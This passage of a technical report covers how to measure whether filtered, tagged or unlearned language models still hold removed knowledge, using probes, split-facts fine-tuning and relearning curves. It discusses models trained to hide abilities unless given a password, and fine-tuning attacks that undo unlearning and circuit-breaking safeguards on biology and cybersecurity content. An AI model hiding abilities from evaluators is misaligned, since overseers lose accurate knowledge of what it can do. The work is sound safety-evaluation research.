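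Another of their tasks asked where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. Each false answer was the right answer to a different problem, so the probe could not tell true from false by the answer alone. On the harder problems its AUC was only 0.581, which shows that this kind of test can also give a result close to chance. Probing a model's own written answers was less reliable. In one comparison, ten surface features such as length and format were better than the activations at predicting whether an answer was right. A fact probe should therefore use prepared statements.

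### Measuring what unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of specific training data from a finished model. Evaluating these methods raises the same problem as tagging, because a model may stop producing information it still holds. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) measured what remains by comparing a model's activations before and after unlearning.

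Let $Y$ be the property that the probes try to predict, $B$ the activations of the original model and $U$ those of the unlearned one. The information that $B$ provides about $Y$ has two parts:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}}^{B} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

The unique part is what unlearning removed, and the shared part is the residual knowledge that both models contain. To estimate the shared part, the researchers train a linear probe on each model and push the probes to make the same predictions. They subtract the probes' average prediction error, measured in bits, from the total uncertainty about $Y$. If $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, that uncertainty is 1 bit. If both probes always give the correct label a probability of 80%, the error is $-\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$ bits and the residual knowledge is about 0.68 bits. If the probes can only guess, the residual knowledge is zero.

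The main test used profiles of invented authors, some of which the models had to unlearn. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, residual knowledge ranged from 0.41 bits after the least effective unlearning method to 0.08 bits after the most effective. Every method left much more knowledge than retraining the model without those profiles, which left only 0.002 bits.

The same calculation could compare a tagged model with an unfiltered one, using a filtered model in place of the retrained one. Goel and colleagues say that their method needs only two versions of a model and could apply to other pairs. However, the probes would need a different target. Their probes predicted whether a text belonged to the set to be forgotten, not whether an answer was right. That worked because the forgotten and retained profiles were the same kind of text. Medical pages are easy to tell from gardening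 pages, so a filtered model would seem to have residual knowledge even if it knew no medicine. If the probes instead predicted whether statements about planted facts were true, the filtered model should score close to zero, and a higher score for the tagged model would indicate that it had retained those facts.

The estimates are imprecise. Every unlearning method started from the same Llama model, so the removed and residual parts should add up to the same total, but the published totals range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Small differences between methods are therefore unreliable, although the gap between 0.41 and 0.002 is too large to dismiss. The estimation method also gives a lower bound, so a high score is better evidence that knowledge remains than a low score is that it has gone. Still, residual knowledge correlated with how easily fine-tuning reversed the unlearning, with coefficients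 of 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families, which suggests that the probes detect something the models can use.

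## Designing a small fine-tuning run that tells recall from new learning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can bring out knowledge that prompts and probes miss, but it can also add new knowledge. Suppose a tagged model names the right treatment for 12% of the invented diseases before fine-tuning on the answers and 96% after. It may have known the answers since pretraining, or it may have just learned them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that recall and new learning both raise accuracy, and that a model with latent knowledge can start from the same score as a model with none.

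Models easily learn new facts from fine-tuning. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the catalogue codes of 800 medical terms. Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9% over 20 passes through the data. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term to look for latent knowledge. The model still learned 69.7% of the terms for which all 50 answers were wrong.

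Learning speed is a clue to whether the model is recalling a code, since it took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a code it had produced at least once in the samples and 11.4 to learn the others. But with only one model, a researcher can't tell how many passes count as fast. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) raise this as their main objection to measuring relearning time.

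### Teaching one half and testing the other

Deeb and Roger instead tested the model on facts left out of the fine-tuning. The researcher starts with a set of independent facts, where knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest, randomly divides them into two groups, then fine-tunes the model on one group and tests it on the other. For example, nobody can work out the treatment for Corran fever from the treatments for other invented diseases. If the model starts giving the right treatment for Corran fever after fine-tuning only on the other diseases, it probably already contained the answer, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to give answers of that kind.

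This split-facts test was designed for unlearning, with a strict definition of removing a fact. For example, a model has fully unlearned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 only if its weights would not have been predictably different had the true year been 1949. A filtered model meets this standard for planted facts, because its weights can't depend on which drug the researcher invented.

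In its main experiments, one study applied three unlearning methods to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning, so most of the information was still in the weights.

The 88% figure includes correct guesses. With four options per question, for example, scores of 66% and 75% give a ratio of 88%. Subtracting the chance score of 25% from both scores lowers the ratio to 82%.

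The test depends on the facts being independent. This was checked for one dataset, a list of random names and birth years, by running the same fine-tuning on a model that had never seen the list. The model scored at best 31.2% on the birth years it wasn't taught, a little above chance. Picking the best result from several learning rates and six passes would push the score up even if the model had learned nothing useful.

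A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. If a model hides each fact in a different part of the network, revealing half of the facts may not reveal the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create this difficult case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% before the split-facts test and 83% after. Tagging should be an easier case, since one tag covers the whole category.

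### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 1,000 planted facts, each giving the treatment for one disease, and randomly chooses 500 to teach, leaving the other 500 to test. Each question offers ten treatments, so guessing scores 10%. Both models get the same fine-tuning examples, except that every question for the tagged model starts with the clean tag and questions for the filtered model have no tag.

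| Model and facts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, taught half | 12% | 96% | 84 points |
| Filtered, taught half | 10% | 91% | 81 points |
| Tagged, untaught half | 12% | 55% | 43 points |
| Filtered, untaught half | 10% | 13% | 3 points |

The scores on the taught half are nearly useless for telling the models apart, because both models could learn those answers from the fine-tuning. On the untaught half, the difference in rises is

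$$(55 - 12) - (13 - 10) = 40 \text{ points}.$$

The filtered model trained on the same examples and gained only 3 points, so the tagged model's additional 40 points must come from what it learned in pretraining. With 500 questions, the standard error of this 40-point difference is roughly 3 points. The filtered model's gain could be noise, or it could reflect better use of the question format.

The researcher should draw the wrong options for the untaught questions only from the untaught half of the diseases. If they come from all 1,000 diseases, about half will be treatments that the model has just learned to link to other diseases. A filtered model that ruled all of these out would score about 20% without knowing anything about the untaught diseases.

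The invented facts left out of every corpus serve as a second control here. If fine-tuning raises the tagged model's score on them from 10% to 20%, part of its 43-point rise does not come from recall.

The planted facts must also come from pretraining, because models seem to store facts added by fine-tuning differently, even though adding them to a finished model would take much less compute. Deeb and Roger added their random birthdays by fine-tuning, and the recovery rate for these was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real and invented faces and landmarks in models that read both images and text. During unlearning, accuracy on the invented ones, which came from fine-tuning, fell sharply within the first pass, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

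### Comparing models with equal starting scores

The tagged and filtered models in the example start within two points of each other. When the starting scores differ more, comparing rises can be misleading. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, where they compared unlearning methods with the split-facts test. They taught 80% of the facts and tested the other 20%.

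On cybersecurity questions, fine-tuning raised one method's score from 20.2% to 37.2% and a modified version's from 25.9% to 31.6%. The modified version's rise was 11.3 points smaller, but half of that apparent improvement comes from its higher starting score. The researchers then saved both models throughout unlearning and compared versions with nearly equal starting accuracy, 23.6% and 23.9%. After fine-tuning, these scored 38.9% and 32.6%. The modified version was still better, but the difference in rises shrank to 6.6 points. On biology questions, matching the starting scores left the difference at about 4 points.

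They recommend using the final score on untaught facts to measure recovered knowledge, and comparing it between models that start at similar levels. A tagged model's starting level depends on the tag. Under the flag tag, the model in the example might score 50% before fine-tuning and 57% after it. The 7-point rise would look like poor retention, even though the model had already shown most of its knowledge before fine-tuning. Under the clean tag, its starting score is close to the filtered model's, so the two models' rises are comparable. An unfiltered model may also start at 50%, in which case only its final score is informative.

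### Choosing the tag and the text

The clean tag should therefore be present in both fine-tuning and testing. A separate run without tags would show how much depends on it.

The closest published parallel to this setup is *The Elicitation Game*, in which Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, which works much like a flag tag. They then tried to bring out the abilities without the password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, few-shot prompts worked fairly well, and editing the activations was not effective. Fine-tuning under the clean tag is a similar test because it tries to bring out the knowledge without the flag tag that normally gives access to it.

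The fine-tuning text can be flagged or unrelated. Flagged facts are the obvious choice because they contradict the pattern that medical text doesn't follow a clean tag, but they aren't always necessary. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger trained a model to unlearn several broad subject areas, then fine-tuned it on some of them and recovered knowledge of another. For a tagged model, a run on the imaginary villages would show how much of the rise comes from practice with the question format.

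### How much of the model to change

A full update can change every weight. A low-rank update, usually called LoRA, freezes the existing weights, trains two thin matrices for each large one, and adds their product to it. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a rank-8 update trains 32,768 numbers instead of about 4.2 million.

Small updates can be enough for elicitation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that low-rank updates restored unlearned answers faster and more fully than full updates did. However, they used a learning rate of 0.0001 for the low-rank runs and 0.000002 for the full ones. Low-rank updates usually need a higher rate, but testing only one rate for each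 type doesn't show which is better when well tuned.

A low-rank update doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other knowledge. In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used rank 64 to teach the model 400 gene terms and withheld another 400. Of the 43 terms the model had right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. These losses were much more common among withheld terms, so fine-tuning on one half of the facts can damage the model's knowledge of the other half.

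Only 22 of the 379 withheld terms that the model got wrong at the start became correct at any point, and the model had shown latent knowledge of nearly all of those 22. This was an ordinary model with patchy knowledge, and nothing had suppressed its answers. A tagged model that has learned the planted facts well should gain far more. The experiment suggests that the split-facts test reveals little about facts that a model has only partly learned.

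### How a badly tuned run imitates ignorance

If the learning rate is too low, fine-tuning barely changes the model. If it is too high, the model memorises the taught answers and loses much of what it knew. Either way, the score on the untaught half stays low, as it would for a model that had never learned the facts. The scores on the taught half and on the village facts help distinguish these cases. These numbers, also invented, are for a tagged model that gets 80% of village questions right before fine-tuning.

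| Learning rate | Taught diseases | Untaught diseases | Villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 16% | 14% | 80% |
| Suitable | 96% | 55% | 79% |
| Too high | 99% | 17% | 34% |

Someone who ran only the first or last setting might conclude that the tagged model contained no more knowledge than the filtered one. Deeb and Roger ran a similar check on a model that its developers had tried to make resistant to fine-tuning. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

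Village facts also matter because fine-tuning on unknown facts can make a model forget known ones, according to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). Every planted disease is new to the filtered model, but the tagged model may know many of them, so the same data could make the filtered model forget more. This hardly affects the result with planted facts, because the filtered model has no knowledge of them to lose. But some real medical facts slip through any filter, and forgetting those could make the filtered model seem to know less than it does.

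Each model needs its own learning-rate search, because a shared rate could decide the comparison. Chew and colleagues found that one unlearning method was clearly better than another at one learning rate and clearly worse at a rate five times higher. They compared the unlearning itself, not the recovery of knowledge, but separately trained models could also respond differently to the same rate.

The search for settings should not use the 500 test questions, since picking the best of many scores favours lucky ones. The researcher can train on 400 of the 500 diseases in the taught half and use the other 100 to choose the settings. For the final run, the researcher trains on all 500 and scores the model once on the untaught half. For the filtered model, any differences between settings would be luck, so the researcher should also train it with the settings that worked best for the tagged model,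 and report its scores at the other settings.

The number of training steps causes similar problems. Yoon and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark's finding that fine-tuning recovers more knowledge when the text is closer in topic to the forgotten material. The original runs made one pass over each dataset, so larger datasets got more updates. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for each dataset and took the best score from any step, most of the apparent advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as related text.

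Taking the best step favours random peaks in accuracy. Xiao and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging accuracy over several neighbouring passes before taking the maximum. The researcher could also use the 100 spare diseases to choose the stopping point. Frequent early tests are worthwhile because recall can appear quickly. Of the withheld gene terms that became correct, half did so within three passes.

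### Scoring each fact before the model learns it

During the first pass through the fine-tuning data, every fact is still untaught when the model first meets it. Donoway and colleagues use this to measure how much a model learns from the data that also helps it with new examples. They add up the loss on each of $n$ examples just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the finished model would lose on $n$ new ones:

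$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the update, $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on untaught examples, and EDL stands for excess description length. Losses are in bits, so guessing among ten treatments gives a loss of about 3.3 per question.

Suppose the tagged model has a loss of 3.3 bits on each of the first 20 diseases, then 1.5 bits on each of the rest and on each in the untaught half, once fine-tuning has brought out its knowledge. Its excess is 20 × 1.8 = 36 bits. The filtered model has a loss of about 3.3 bits on every new disease throughout, so its excess is close to zero, as the theory predicts for random labels. Teaching it all 500 answers from scratch would take about 1,660 bits.

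If a model improves a lot after training on very little information, that suggests it already had the knowledge. *Bits That Count* reports that, when an ability is latent, a few bits from a single example can in many cases bring out much of the model's maximum performance. The measured improvement depends on the learning rate and other settings, so this test needs the same tuning as the split-facts test. The improvement can be negative if long training makes the model overconfident about facts it doesn't know.

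As with loss on held-out pages, the measurement should cover only the answer and leave out stock phrases such as "The treatment is". Training can cover more text, since Deeb and Roger recovered the most knowledge when they trained on the question, the answer letter and the answer together.

### When similar wording is enough

Taught and untaught questions usually have the same wording, and this shared wording can matter more than a shared subject. Yoon and colleagues started with a model trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used unlearning to suppress its knowledge of ten of them. They tested whether the model could give these ten authors' full names from details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, while another contained similarly worded requests for the full names of different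 authors.

The similarly worded questions restored the suppressed names much more effectively. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, they brought names back within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored nothing. The researchers explain this by comparing the loss on different parts of the answer, which showed that unlearning had suppressed the repeated phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the names. Fine-tuning on the same phrase with other names restored the phrase, and the suppressed names with it. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, fine-tuning no longer restored the names after 50 unlearning steps.

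To rule out new learning, they ran the same fine-tuning on a model that had never trained on the ten authors. It got 0% of the names right at every step they tested. This is better evidence than reading through the fine-tuning data would have given, because one of the questions about the same authors gives an author's name with his birthplace, which might seem to leak the answer to a test question.

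The filtered model plays this role for a tagged model, provided that both get the same text, wording and number of steps. The researcher should also fine-tune both models on village sentences built like the medical ones. If a test question is based on "Doctors treat Corran fever with ulvarin", a matching sentence might be "Builders roof Tarn Hollow with slate". A third run can use village sentences with different wording. If the matching sentences raise the tagged model's score on diseases but leave the filtered model's unchanged, the tagged model retained those facts, and similar wording was enough to elicit them.

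This may not happen with tagging. Unlearning makes particular phrases less likely, whereas a tagged model learns that some kinds of text don't follow a clean tag. Village sentences fit that pattern whatever their wording, so they may do little to change it. If they have no effect, the tagged model could still know every treatment, and the researcher would need the run on the taught diseases to find out whether it does.

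## How quickly filtered models acquire what was removed

The filtered model is the control in these fine-tuning tests. If it can learn the removed material from a few pages, a quick improvement in a tagged model is weak evidence that the tagged model had retained that material. Four studies have measured how far filtered models fall behind on the removed subject and how much training they need to catch up. Their results seem to differ by a factor of thousands.

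### Reading a relearning curve

A relearning curve plots a model's score on flagged knowledge against the amount of fine-tuning. Researchers also draw this curve for filtered models, although these models are learning the subject for the first time rather than relearning it.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a filtered model and an unfiltered one on the medical pages that the filter removed, and tests both with four-option questions about the planted diseases. The scores in this example are invented.

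| Fine-tuning tokens | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 60% |
| 1 million | 27% | 62% |
| 10 million | 40% | 64% |
| 50 million | 55% | 66% |
| 100 million | 61% | 67% |

Researchers usually read one of two numbers from such a curve. One is the amount of fine-tuning that the filtered model needs to match the unfiltered model. If $S_F(t)$ is the filtered model's score after $t$ tokens, and $S_U(0)$ is the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning, this is

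$$T = \min\{t : S_F(t) \ge S_U(0)\}.$$

In the table, $T$ is somewhere between 50 and 100 million tokens. The researcher would have to test the model more often to narrow it down. The other number is the score difference that remains after a fixed budget $B$:

$$G(B) = S_U(0) - S_F(B).$$

After 10 million tokens, the difference is 20 points. When the score is a loss, lower is better, so the signs are reversed.

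Both formulas compare the filtered model with the unfiltered model as it was before fine-tuning. This baseline suits a developer who wants to know when the filter has stopped making a practical difference, but it is less suitable for comparing knowledge, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the style of the text and the format of the questions. After 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, the filtered model scores higher than the unfiltered model originally did, but 6 points lower than an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning.

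### Ten thousand steps on biology

*Deep Ignorance* reports the longest fine-tuning run on a language model. Its filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them on a research collection of 24,453 documents about the filtered subject. Each run went through the collection twice, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They did this twice with full updates and twice with low-rank updates for each model, and averaged the results.

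Measured by accuracy on the biology test, with the answer options shown or hidden, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models that relied on safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

In a second experiment, which is more informative about latent knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology documents. Circuit breaking soon stopped working and the biology score of the model that relied on it rose, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General articles are a poor source of specialist biology, so the model with circuit breaking almost certainly had the answers already from its unfiltered pretraining. The filtered models had no such knowledge for the fine-tuning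 to bring out.

The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Their training text is part of a set of data and test questions that cost over $200,000 to make.

### Three steps on medical text

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a far smaller budget in *DETER*. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the 20% of the text that a classifier rated most medical. On a test sample, this strict filter removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

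They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. After every step they measured the loss on other PubMed articles, and they counted how many tokens the filtered model needed to reach the unfiltered model's original loss. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words). Each step used 40,960 tokens, so this took only two or three steps.

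The smallest filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens. The budgets for the two sizes differ by less than one step, so model size had little effect on the budget. But as a share of pretraining, the budget fell about twelvefold, from 0.006% to 0.0005%, mostly because the larger model had trained on nine times as much text. A falling share therefore doesn't mean larger models learn the subject from much less text. Rathi and Radford, who introduced this test, plotted their budgets as a share of pretraining and also found that the share fell with size.

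The filtering method made a moderate difference in the experiments. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens removed needed about nine times as much fine-tuning as one trained with medical documents removed. Loss masking roughly doubled the amount needed.

Rathi and Radford also tested RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of a subject towards a random direction. To match the unfiltered model, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. That is a small advantage for the RMU model, which had presumably trained on medical text before the method suppressed what it learned. A researcher who compared only token counts could easily mistake suppressed knowledge for missing knowledge.

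### What the 7,000-fold figure measures

The 7,000-fold figure from Rathi and Radford, described earlier, compares the pretraining compute of filtered and unfiltered models with equal loss on medical text, without any fine-tuning. They plotted loss against pretraining compute for unfiltered models of several sizes and read off the compute at which the loss equaled the filtered model's.

They gave each model training text in proportion to its size, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The matching unfiltered model would therefore have about

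$$\frac{1.8\text{ billion}}{\sqrt{7000}} \approx 22\text{ million parameters}.$$

Removing the medical tokens made a model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model with 22 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating beyond the trained models. The 30-fold figure for document filtering corresponds to an ordinary model with about 330 million parameters.

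These ratios look dramatic partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10% (an invented rate), a 7,000-fold increase would lower it by only about a third, and a 30-fold increase by about 14%.

The ratio also doesn't predict how much fine-tuning the model needs. A large filtered model already has English and general knowledge, which it can use to learn medical writing quickly, while a small unfiltered model has to learn English, general knowledge and medicine together. Token removal was over 200 times as effective as document filtering when measured by compute efficiency, but it raised the fine-tuning requirement only about ninefold.

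### Equal text loss, unequal knowledge

The filtered models in *DETER* also probably caught up so fast because they were measured by text loss, which reflects vocabulary and style as well as facts. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model with 521 million parameters had a loss on PubMed text only 0.23 higher than the unfiltered model's, which means it gave each actual token about 21% less probability on average.

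The gap was much larger on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi gave each model a question without answer options and measured its loss on the correct answer. The filtered model's loss was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it gave each token of the correct answer about 75% less probability.

They measured this loss again when each model, at every size except the largest, first matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text. The table shows the results for models with 521 million parameters. Its last two columns give the extra loss on medical answers compared with the original unfiltered model.

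| Treatment | Tokens to match on PubMed text | Extra loss on answers before | Extra loss on answers at the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 |

When each of the four models matched the unfiltered model at predicting PubMed text, it was still far worse at predicting the answers to medical questions. The document-filtered model's loss on those answers had risen slightly, perhaps because fine-tuning on research articles made it worse at handling questions in general. Its loss also rose by 0.24 on biology questions and by 0.09 on other questions, but disruption on that scale would explain only a small part of its extra loss of 1.54 on the medical answers.

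The likely explanation is that the model learned the style of medical articles before it learned many facts. From about 60 passages of 2,048 tokens, it can learn to expect section headings, citations, dosages and phrases such as "patients were randomised", but that is too little text to contain the answers to thousands of questions about different diseases.

The comparison also favored the filtered model because the unfiltered model wasn't fine-tuned on PubMed. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, which are written differently from research articles. Suppose that missing facts account for 0.10 of the original loss gap of 0.23, and unfamiliar vocabulary for the other 0.13. A few steps of fine-tuning would teach the filtered model the vocabulary. They would also lower its loss by another 0.10 by improving its predictions of headings and citations, which neither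 model could predict well before. The two models would then have equal losses, even though the filtered model hadn't learned any of the missing facts. The same fine-tuning would have improved the unfiltered model's predictions of headings and citations by the same amount, leaving a gap of 0.10.

For the RMU row, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model, which made the right answers extremely improbable. Four steps of fine-tuning reversed most of this, but the extra loss stopped falling close to the level of the model with filtering alone. Fine-tuning could remove the suppression that RMU added, but the filtered model had learned few medical facts in the first place.

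Their own method, suppression during pretraining, shows that slower learning during fine-tuning doesn't have to mean a model started with less knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making that text less probable. This also made the subject harder to learn, raising the fine-tuning requirement at the largest model size from 0.10 to 2.09 million tokens. The model with filtering alone had not learned from those documents either, so a difference in retained facts is unlikely to explain the 20-fold increase.

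Question accuracy is also an imperfect measure of whether a model has acquired what was removed. *Deep Ignorance* tried to strengthen its filtering by adding synthetic documents full of false biology to the last stage of training, in the hope of lowering the filtered models' scores on the biology test even further. Training on these documents often raised the scores instead. The paper suggests that the documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the questions. A rising test score is therefore convincing only alongside controls such as hidden answer options and invented facts.

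### When the removed data comes back

These experiments fine-tuned models on text that differed from what the filter had removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) instead gave filtered models the withheld data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as other language models predict words.

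The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed all proteins from viruses, along with similar sequences from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the data. They tested the models against laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein. Each model ranked the mutations by how well it predicted the altered protein would work, and the researchers compared this ranking with the measured one using rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

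On 18 experiments with viral proteins, the largest filtered model had an average correlation of 0.141, which was 0.116 below the unfiltered model's. The researchers then trained the filtered model on 1.31 billion tokens of the withheld viral sequences, about 0.4% of its pretraining budget. This raised the filtered model's average to 0.025 above the unfiltered model's, a difference well within the noise.

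An average can hide failures on particular proteins. On a separate collection of 45 experiments, each fine-tuned model scored more than 0.05 below its unfiltered counterpart on at most two, and the largest shortfall was 0.136.

In a test that resembles fine-tuning on unrelated text, Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its average score on the viral experiments rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which still led by 0.091, so the gap between the two had shrunk by only about a fifth. Most of the filtered model's apparent recovery was therefore a general improvement at the task.

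In the protein experiments, task performance recovered before loss, the reverse of the order in the medical experiments. At 3 billion parameters, the filtered model recovered its average correlation on the collection of 45 experiments after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). Its loss on the slowest group of viral sequences took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs to recover. One possible reason is that the unfiltered model had already trained on sequences just like those in the fine-tuning data, so the filtered model could not catch up just by learning a style that the unfiltered model had not been trained on.

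### Comparing the four results

The headline numbers come from different measurements, so dividing one by another doesn't show which filter worked best.

| Study | Largest filtered model | What it measured | Training on the removed subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters | Accuracy on biology questions | 305 million tokens | The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps |
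| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Pretraining compute at equal loss on medical text | None | Token removal cost a factor of 7,000 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on PubMed text | 0.10 million tokens | Matched the original unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Rank correlation on viral proteins | 1.31 billion tokens | No measurable gap |

The two results that appear to conflict most are 305 million and 0.10 million tokens, which differ by a factor of about 3,000. They can both be correct, because filtered models quickly learn to predict text about a removed subject but take much longer to learn the facts. The models with 521 million parameters, for example, matched another model's loss on medical articles but remained much worse at answering medical questions.

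The measure probably doesn't account for the whole ratio, because the two studies also used different subjects, model sizes and fine-tuning settings. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that reached the target soonest. For their smallest filtered model, switching to a different optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, raised the number of tokens needed from 0.13 million to 0.27 million. Tracking both text loss and question accuracy in the same filtered language model for hundreds of millions of tokens would show how much of the ratio comes from the measure, but none of the four studies did this.

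*Deep Ignorance* presents 305 million tokens as an amount of fine-tuning that the models resisted, but Maiwald and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to that many tokens. The figure is therefore better treated as the length of the run than as a measured value of $T$.

### Using the filtered curve as a baseline

These four studies show how quickly a model can learn a subject that its pretraining left out, which is the baseline for a tagged model's learning curve. None of them trained a tagged model, so they can't show whether one would recover under the clean tag, or how quickly.

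Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a tagged model and a filtered model on the same medical pages, none of which mentions Corran fever. After three steps, both might write fluent medical prose and have almost the same loss on new medical pages. If only the tagged model also gives ulvarin a much higher probability as the treatment for Corran fever, the difference comes from pretraining. A curve based only on text loss wouldn't show this difference, so the split-facts test scores answers that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain.

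The filtered baseline has to come from the same experiment as the tagged model. A budget of 0.10 million tokens applies to one kind of model, one filter and one collection of articles, so a tagged model that recovered after 0.05 million tokens in another experiment would not necessarily have retained anything. The researcher should also test both models after every step at the beginning. If the first test comes after 500 steps, the filtered model may already have caught up on text loss, and the results will omit the part of the curve that could distinguish the two models.

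Fine-tuning on unrelated text should give a second useful baseline. In *Deep Ignorance*, it left the filtered models' scores unchanged, so a rise in a tagged model's score after the same fine-tuning would be good evidence of latent knowledge. An unchanged score would be inconclusive, as with the village sentences.

The tagged model has been trained to treat medical text as unlikely under the clean tag, whereas the filtered model has no such training to undo. The tagged model's loss on medical pages could therefore also start higher than the filtered model's and then fall steeply, as it did in the models treated with RMU. The steep fall would show that fine-tuning had removed the suppression, but not that the suppression had been hiding any medical knowledge.

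## Calculating the gap between behaviour and knowledge

A tagged model that scores 58% on questions about invented diseases might have kept nearly all the flagged knowledge or very little, depending on where that score lies between the filtered and unfiltered models' scores on the same questions.

### Retention and the gap

Let $U$, $F$ and $T$ be the scores of the unfiltered, filtered and tagged models on the same questions about flagged content. Retention is

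$$R = \frac{T - F}{U - F}.$$

At 0, the tagged model knows no more than a model that never trained on the flagged documents. At 1, it knows as much as a model that trained on them without tags. The gap between behaviour and knowledge is the retention under elicitation minus the retention under the clean tag:

$$G = R_{\text{elicited}} - R_{\text{clean}}.$$

Suppose the three models get these scores (all invented):

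| Condition | Unfiltered | Filtered | Tagged | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default use, with the clean tag for the tagged model | 62% | 30% | 36% | 6/32 = 0.19 |
| Solved examples, with the flag tag for the tagged model | 64% | 33% | 58% | 25/31 = 0.81 |

The gap is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. By default the tagged model shows about a fifth of what the flagged text taught the unfiltered model, and elicitation brings out another three fifths.

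The 22-point rise in the tagged model's score is a poor measure of the gap because the same examples also helped the other two models.

Retention also removes the effect of guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate $g$, its score is $k + (1-k)g$. When all three scores have this form with the same $g$, the guessing rate cancels:

$$R = \frac{k_T - k_F}{k_U - k_F}.$$

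The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose a chance score, which mattered so much in Anthropic's paired comparison.

The formula suits facts better than propensities such as toxicity. For example, the filtered model Maini's group tested complied with more harmful requests than the unfiltered one. Scores like these make $U - F$ negative, so retention has no sensible meaning.

### When the ratio becomes unstable

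Retention is unreliable when the unfiltered and filtered models have similar scores. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 34%, the filtered model 31% and the tagged model 33% on facts that appeared in only a few documents. Retention is 2/3. If each score shifts by one point, to 33%, 32% and 34%, retention becomes 2. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so shifts of this size are common.

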